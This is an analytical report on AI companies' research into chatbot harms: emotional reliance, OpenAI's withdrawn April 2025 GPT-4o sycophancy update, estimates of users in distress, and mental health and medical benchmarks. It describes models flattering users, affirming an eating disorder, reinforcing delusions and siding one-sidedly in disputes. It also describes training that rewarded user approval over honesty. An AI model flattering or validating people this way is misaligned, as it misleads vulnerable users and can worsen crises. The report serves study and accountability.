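Some press coverage of OpenAI's studies ignored the question of causation. Vice, in a headline listed in MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*, announced that people who use ChatGPT too much "Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It". In its own summary, OpenAI had described the link with long daily use as correlational and "not causal". Addiction is also a stronger claim than a higher score on a dependence questionnaire. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots found insufficient evidence of either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

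### What OpenAI did with the results

The safety researchers took one practical idea from the project, prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees told the reporters that some of their colleagues considered the sample too small and the design not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed, and OpenAI added the prompts only months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected.

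Sceptics inside the company were right that the trial could not show that long use caused the harm, but that is a weak reason to shelve a reminder that is inexpensive and easy to withdraw. The complaint is also odd because OpenAI, with more than 400 million weekly users, could have run a larger trial. It could have offered the reminder to a random half of a group of heavy users and then asked both halves how they were doing. Phang and colleagues think that people should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which would have made the trial slower and more expensive but still possible.

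The charge that OpenAI was slow to use its research on emotional reliance is well supported. The company published unflattering results about its heaviest users within months of collecting the data. But when it released the overly agreeable update a month after publication, its pre-release checks did not yet include this research.

### Anthropic's count of emotional conversations

Anthropic published its first report on the subject, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), three months after OpenAI's. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) described it as the company's first formal acknowledgment that people turn to Claude for emotional support. Researchers used an automated tool called Clio to pick out the emotional conversations from about 4.5 million on free and paid accounts, without reading them. They found 131,484, or 2.9%. Most were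 requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

These figures depend heavily on the definition. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) put personal use of all kinds at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when more people seek emotional support. The 2.9% is also a share of conversations, not of people. A conversation with 200 messages counts the same as one with five, and a person who confides in Claude once a week but uses it for work every day adds far more work conversations than emotional ones.

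Claude resisted what the user said or asked in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. People's messages became slightly more positive as the conversations went on, and Anthropic concluded from this that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns. That conclusion is too strong because, as Anthropic notes in a footnote, people may describe a problem at the start and then discuss it in more neutral language. This would produce the same trend even if the conversation didn't help them.

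The study also left out the cases that worry critics most, including extreme use and the reinforcement of delusions. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet studied whether pleasant conversations lead to dependence. The researchers looked at single conversations and did not follow users over time, so they could not have detected such an effect.

### Conversations that may weaken a person's judgement

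In January 2026, two Anthropic researchers and two outside co-authors published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking them, or write every message that a user sends to a romantic partner.

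Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude risked distorting a person's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

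Although the rate is low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality. A person's risk also adds up over time. If such conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of at least one in a year. They are surely not spread evenly, so fewer people would be affected, but those people would have many such conversations.

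As for actual rather than potential harm, the researchers found signs that a person had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a person had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot.

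The measurements are rough in other ways. A Claude model did the grading, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. But the scale had only four levels, so a grade of "severe" where a person chose "moderate" would count as within one level, and the headline rates concern severe cases. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. Private analysis does not require this limit, since OpenAI had already followed heavy users for three months by linking automated labels to their accounts without storing their messages for the study.

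Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement. Training models on such ratings could therefore teach them to do more of what creates this potential. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much.

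Among rated conversations, the problem also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not tell whether it came from changes in the models or in who was leaving ratings. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to publish either result.

### From measurement to training

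Anthropic's follow-up, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026), comes closer to showing that a company acted on its research. Researchers sampled 1 million conversations from about 639,000 users, who sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of their conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships, often because it sided with the user after hearing only their account. It also gave in more often when people argued with it.

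Anthropic turned these patterns into practice scenarios for training its next models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the whole improvement. The test measured only the models' answers and did not track what happened to the people who received them.

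Both companies' studies have that gap. Participants in OpenAI's trial reported how they felt, but the trial lasted only four weeks. OpenAI's analysis of heavy users lasted three months but relied on automated labels, and Anthropic's studies covered conversations one at a time. The year-long studies of chatbot users by Folk and Dunn and by Zhang and colleagues came from universities, although OpenAI and Anthropic are much better placed to find heavy users and ask them a year later how they are. None of this evidence shows how Google, Meta or xAI have handled the same problem.

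## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. The decision to release it is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and employees later described the events to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

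### How the update reached users

Engineers prepared many versions of the update, each with slightly different training. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some of its users. The winner was a version called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also gave HH a "vibe check", an informal test in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it responds as it should. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated people in over-the-top language.

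The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal test results didn't include that discussion. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

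OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users started complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article that cites Bloomberg, ChatGPT responded with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

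By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the HH update. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting less than a week could reach many people.

### Why the training rewarded flattery

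OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure different things, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The model's resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

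For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

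To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone asks ChatGPT to assess a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus a weight times the approval score.

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
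| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Honest |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.86 | Honest |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.22 | Flattering |

The ranking reverses once the weight passes 0.75. The primary signal scores the honest reply 0.3 higher in every row, but at the highest weight this lead is too small to keep that reply ranked first. If two separate changes each added 0.4 to the weight, engineers who tested either one alone would find nothing wrong. The real system is far more complicated, and OpenAI's review doesn't give the actual weights or explain what the primary signal measures.

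The example assumes that people rate flattery above honesty, and they often do, partly because they rate an answer right after reading it. The owner of the weak business plan clicks the thumbs-up while enjoying the praise, and learns that it was wrong only when the business fails. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

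Experimental evidence also suggests that people favour flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on sycophancy, describes a study with 2,405 participants that Stanford researchers published in Science in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person, but they trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A company that judged the chatbot by ratings or return visits would therefore have concluded that the flattering version was better.

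This is also why the A/B test falsely reassured OpenAI. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. HH had been trained towards answers that users approve of, so it was likely to do well on a test of approval. The vibe check was more informative because the people doing it were not judging whether they had enjoyed the conversation.

### The tests that were missing

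OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was working on one, and that some AI experts were astounded that it didn't already have one. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid.

It is less certain that Anthropic's 2022 evaluation would have caught HH. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that early tests mostly looked at whether a model agrees with opinions or claims the user has stated. For example, a model might recommend different policies to a liberal and a conservative. HH's faults were broader. It praised people's ideas, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered models that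 openly give up a correct answer to agree with the user, but only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or character, and 11 validation of the user's emotions.

Closer tests existed, though. The 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model inflates its feedback on a piece of writing to please the user. OpenAI could also have written its own test between the vibe check and the release. A few dozen prompts that invited flattery would probably have been enough, given how quickly ordinary users found the problem.

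The tests that could stop a launch were, in OpenAI's words, "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though the company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It had extensive tests for frontier risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than the one for the safety risks it already tracked.

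Critics could reasonably cite that admission to support their wider complaint, because the fault was in ordinary conversation, where OpenAI's checks were weakest. But the admission describes how OpenAI approved releases, and gives little information about how much research the company did on either kind of risk.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The earlier version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI said that it gave "more balanced responses". However, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it.

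OpenAI withdrew HH within days but didn't release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, so the usual account, in which OpenAI made a mistake and fixed it within a week, is too generous. The first warnings also came before HH was released. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI over his suicide, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT that month.

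This evidence shows that OpenAI judged GG acceptable mainly by comparison with HH, when it still had no established measure of how sycophantic either was. It does not prove that GG caused a particular person's crisis.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its first post within days of the withdrawal. The software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but thought it more notable that the company had published anything. In a longer review on 2 May, a week after the release, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", described how testers had been ignored, and admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy. Few companies publish this much about a bad product decision, and most of what critics now say about the episode comes from OpenAI's account.

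The company also promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- Problems with behaviour, including personality, deception and hallucination, could block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

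The second promise matters most because it addresses the decision to release HH. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have been enough to hold HH back. A sycophancy test alone would catch only the kinds of flattery its designers had thought of.

OpenAI's explanation is less convincing where it says that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI had published its research with MIT only a month before, so some of its staff knew a good deal about the subject, even if the people who approved updates did not use that knowledge.

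OpenAI had research on emotional reliance, a written rule against sycophancy, and testers who noticed that something was wrong, but none of these stopped the release. The episode is much stronger evidence that companies fail to act on what they know than that they don't study product harms. A larger research budget would probably not have kept HH from the public, but giving the testers a veto would have.

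The missing test complicates this verdict slightly, because building one is a kind of research and OpenAI had not finished it. But the basic idea had been public for years and a competitor had already used it, so it is hard to say that nobody had studied the problem.

### How sycophantic current models are

OpenAI's models scored better on sycophancy after the episode. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark results website Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better.

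More recent sycophancy figures from OpenAI are harder to find. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for new default models in ChatGPT, has results for mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm and hallucination, but none for sycophancy. The company may well still run the test, and it never promised to publish every score, but readers cannot tell from the card whether the new models flatter people more or less than the ones they replaced.

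Anthropic still reports on sycophancy when it releases models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both makes sense because training only against flattery could easily make a chatbot needlessly negative.

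Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance found the highest rate of sycophancy in conversations about spirituality, at 38%, but Anthropic focused its new training on relationships because there were many more of those conversations. By its figures, relationships accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance. Focusing on them is a sensible way to help the most people, though a false belief about spirits may do more damage than one-sided advice about a boyfriend. The newer models also improved across guidance topics overall.

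Tests by outsiders give very different results depending on what they count as sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes simple tests, such as whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts a correct answer when the user objects. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, had a sycophancy rate of 0% on nearly all of them, and the highest rate was under 7%. On a different test, which used Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing in five of ten cases. Ten cases is a tiny sample, and Haiku graded its own answers, but larger studies also find that models do worse on this kind of question.

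In the Science study, Stanford researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. People who read users' accounts endorsed their actions 39% of the time, and Lee reports that the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. On about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Reddit commenters have chosen to judge strangers, so they may be harsher than a good friend would be. Even so, a chatbot that sides with half of the people whom most commenters blamed gives those people little useful criticism. The study came out in March 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

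Rankings of the companies are even less reliable. Ye and colleagues compared two benchmarks that rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. Gemini is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures whether a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, even though OpenAI had trained it to be less so.

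Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, and 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts mostly recognised open flattery as sycophantic but were divided about softened criticism and a reassuring tone. Those forms are also among the least studied, and a release test built around factual disputes would miss them.

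## OpenAI's estimates and tests of users in distress

From early 2023, OpenAI trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and to point people towards help. But according to the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators did not look for signs of self-harm or psychological distress among its users until 2025, although they did look for fraud, influence operations (covert propaganda campaigns) and child exploitation. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Without a systematic search, nobody could tell what share of all cases these were.

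OpenAI described weaknesses in its safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post published the month Adam Raine's parents sued the company. ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. The classifiers that block dangerous content sometimes underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI had also concentrated on acute self-harm, so ChatGPT could miss other crises. For example, if a user who hadn't slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions.

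### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common distress is among ChatGPT users. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, roughly what ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
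| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The message figure for suicide has a wider definition, which includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.)

The rows overlap because the same person can show signs of both suicidal intent and attachment to the chatbot. The number of different people is therefore between 1.2 million and 2.96 million a week. The number over a year would be higher, since different people have crises in different weeks.

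People who quote the figures tend to drop the qualifications. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), write that roughly 1.2 million weekly users "indicate a suicide plan or intent". OpenAI's phrase was "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", which allows for false alarms, such as a novelist writing a character's suicide note.

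False alarms can greatly distort an estimate of something rare, even if the detector would look extremely accurate in an ordinary test. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 630 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false cases, and the estimate is 0.16%, more than twice the true rate. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, the estimate is 0.07%, which is almost exactly right.

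OpenAI could correct for such errors if it knew how common they were, but missed cases are very hard to find. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, reviewers would have to read about a million randomly chosen messages to find 100 that do. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false positives to catch more real cases and that its estimates may change materially, but it gives no error rates or ranges. The estimates would also miss people who hide their distress from the chatbot, so it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low.

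The estimates also do not show how much of this distress ChatGPT caused. Some people in any group of 800 million will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. ChatGPT may have made some of these people worse and helped others, and both would appear in the same row of the table.

OpenAI had an unusual chance to learn more about whether ChatGPT causes users' distress. If it kept the conversations from its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update, it could run its new detector on them and compare how often each group showed signs of distress. A higher rate among people who had the flattering version would be some evidence that it brought on or worsened their symptoms, although people might also confide more in a chatbot that flatters them. The test may have been too short or too small to catch many crises, but the comparison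 would take little work.

### The claimed fall in poor replies

OpenAI released an updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and said that its replies fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often in these kinds of conversation than the August version's did. OpenAI estimated this figure itself from live conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, but they did not produce the figure.

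Some clinicians wrote ideal answers or gave general advice, while psychiatrists and psychologists compared just over 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones. The published comparisons use the older GPT-4o as the baseline. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor replies, live estimate (against August GPT-5) | Poor replies in automated tests, August to October | Fall in poor replies, clinicians' ratings (against GPT-4o) |
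|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

The clinicians saw a much smaller improvement than the other two measures suggest. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor replies, the total fall since GPT-4o should have been about 74%, but the clinicians found a fall of 39%. They rated deliberately difficult conversations and may have had stricter standards, so the figures don't contradict each other. The clinicians' figure still seems the most trustworthy, because qualified people read the replies.

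Even clinicians often disagreed about what counts as a good reply. Any two reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. This is only moderate agreement, because if half the replies were bad, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Bentley and colleagues got higher agreement with a detailed scoring guide and trained raters. Their clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the study had only six raters and 90 simulated conversations.

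OpenAI also did not report how often ChatGPT gave poor replies in live conversations, before or after the update. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 40% to 14%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent had one such conversation a week, a 3.5% rate would leave 42,000 people a week with a poor reply, and a 14% rate would leave 168,000.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI defined a good reply, trained the model to follow that definition and then measured how closely it did so. This is a normal way to build software, and a company has to define good behaviour somehow. But the test can show only that the model follows the definition, and a mistake in the definition would affect both the training and the score.

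The October work changed how OpenAI approves models. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies for future releases. These additions addressed the gap OpenAI had admitted after withdrawing the flattering update, and came seven months after it published its research with MIT. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives baseline safety results for the August and October versions. OpenAI therefore turned its research on this harm into a release test, but only after the public had learned of several tragedies.

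### Remembering danger from one chat to the next

If a person mentions suicide on Monday and asks about the dose of a medicine on Thursday, the second question may look harmless on its own. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was studying how to recognise such cases, and in May 2026 it described a method in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use a note for a limited time, and only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then refuse to give details it would otherwise provide, or try to calm the person and guide them towards help.

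OpenAI tested the change in simulated high-risk conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%. As with the October figures, OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 70% safe responses to 97%, or from 40% to 56%, which would still be alarming.

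The notes can also be wrong. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An invented detail about someone's state of mind could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in a later chat. Some people will also dislike the company keeping such notes. OpenAI found that adding the notes made no meaningful difference to which responses people preferred in ordinary chats. The method covers self-harm and violence, so it does little for someone whose delusion or dependence builds up over months.

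### MentalHealthBench

Most mental health tests for chatbots focus on emergencies, which are a small part of what people discuss. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented an open benchmark that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people trying to support someone else. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-generated Chinese news brief, the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers. According to the brief, experts from 22 countries wrote 5,262 criteria for judging the replies and weighted them by importance. The approach resembles that of HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of medical answers.

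Weighted criteria suit ordinary conversations, where a reply can be good in some ways and poor in others. They are riskier in an emergency if a warm tone and practical advice can make up for one dangerous sentence. VERA-MH, the suicide test that Bentley and colleagues studied, avoids this by rating a chatbot on each aspect of safety according to the worst thing it does.

Two weeks later, OpenAI included MentalHealthBench in the system card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), alongside tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can also run it on OpenAI's models and its competitors'. But a developer can train a model on the published conversations, deliberately or by accident, and get a score that overstates how well the model handles new conversations.

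### Good replies and better outcomes

MentalHealthBench measures what a chatbot writes, as do nearly all the other tests in this field. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that most evaluations measure what models can do rather than how they affect people. But their benchmark scores ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations, so it doesn't measure effects on people either. It does test more relevant behaviour, such as whether a model supports a user's own learning, which was a common weakness among the models.

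Simulation lets researchers repeat the same crisis with many models without harming anyone. But the simulated users are also language models, and clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues gave them mixed ratings for realism. Even a perfect simulation could not show whether a real person called the hotline, felt patronised and closed the app, or was still alive a month later.

Finding that out would take a randomised study of users, such as one in which half of a consenting group got safety summaries a few weeks before the rest. Delaying a safeguard for people at risk is defensible when nobody knows whether it helps, and companies stagger releases anyway. Suicide attempts are rare enough that even a large study might miss an effect on them, so researchers would probably have to rely on milder outcomes, such as whether people sought help. OpenAI's trial with MIT did not cover crises.

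### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim that its models have improved. In August 2026, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours Transluce measured. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

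Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so those percentages are not rates for real users. It tested the oldest models through their programming interfaces because they were no longer available in the companies' apps, and they may have behaved differently there. Where it could compare current models in the apps and through the interfaces, the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that listed sources of help. The remaining failures often came when a model treated a request as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

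OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised data on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and Transluce used it to make the simulations more realistic. The contribution was modest, but only the two companies have this data.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark whose developers checked their synthetic conversations against real ones, found that current models could perform "remarkably well" when signs of suicide risk, domestic violence or substance misuse emerged over as many as 20 turns. But Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. Both findings can be true because recognising a crisis and acting on it are different skills. Transluce found that newer models put people in touch with human support more often than older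 ones, though they may still fail often.

### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, and promised stronger protections and a focus on learning. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses media and technology for children, called the product "unsafe" and an "unacceptable risk", Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. The testers found failures in five key areas, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

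Robbie Torney, who directs the group's AI programmes, said that parents would expect three things from OpenAI's announcements: that the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, would not act like the child's friend, and would help with learning instead of doing the homework. He said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently than the previous version of ChatGPT" on all three. A benchmark of replies could miss a failure on the first, because a model can answer a suicidal teenager well while the system for alerting parents does nothing.

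OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety first, encourages them to seek support in the real world, treats them according to their age and is open about how its systems should behave. The dispute is mainly about whether the product does what the company announced. The improvement Transluce measured doesn't settle it, because safer models could have made every version of ChatGPT better while the teen version added little.

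### The people who read the worst conversations

Some conversations reach a human reviewer. Pulitzer Center describes a tiny team that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages. One member, called Sarah in the article, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI also called the team that reviewed threats to other people in August 2025 "small". Those reviewers could ban accounts, and the company might report an imminent threat of serious violence to the police.

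OpenAI said then that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The policy is reasonable, because people may stop confiding in a chatbot if doing so could bring the police. It also meant that a suicidal adult depended mostly on the model's reply.

If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show possible signs of suicidal intent, OpenAI would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers for that category alone. A company with a billion weekly users could conceivably hire that many, but thousands of employees would then be reading its customers' most private messages. Automated detection could narrow the list to the most urgent cases, which a much smaller team could handle, but only if the classifiers stopped underestimating how serious conversations are.

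## Research on medical, legal and financial advice

AI companies have studied their chatbots' medical advice far more than their financial advice, and they have published very little about legal advice to ordinary people. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask it about money.

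### How HealthBench scores an answer

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, an open benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped build it. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation that lists what a good reply should include or avoid. TechRound reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades each reply against its rubric, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

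For example, suppose someone writes that their father's face has drooped and his speech is slurred. An invented rubric for this conversation might give two replies these scores:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that this may be a stroke | +6 | No | Yes |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | +4 | No | Yes |
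| Suggests giving aspirin while waiting | −6 | No | Yes |
| Score | out of 20 | 10 (0.50) | 14 (0.70) |

Reply B gets the top score, even though aspirin could make things much worse if the father is bleeding into his brain. Adding up points carries the same risk here as in MentalHealthBench, though heavier penalties can reduce it.

On HealthBench, which is scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI reported 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. On the hardest conversations, GPT-4o scored 0 and o3 scored 31.6. In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, performed about as well as the company's slower frontier models on a group of health tests. The best models may now be too close for HealthBench to separate. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health and found the leaders statistically tied.

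HealthBench Professional, one of OpenAI's newer tests, covers questions from clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), the test's developers picked its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the length of a reply can influence automated grading, and that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. This is sensible because a rubric that rewards each useful fact also rewards a model for including as many facts as it can, and a frightened person may miss the most important one.

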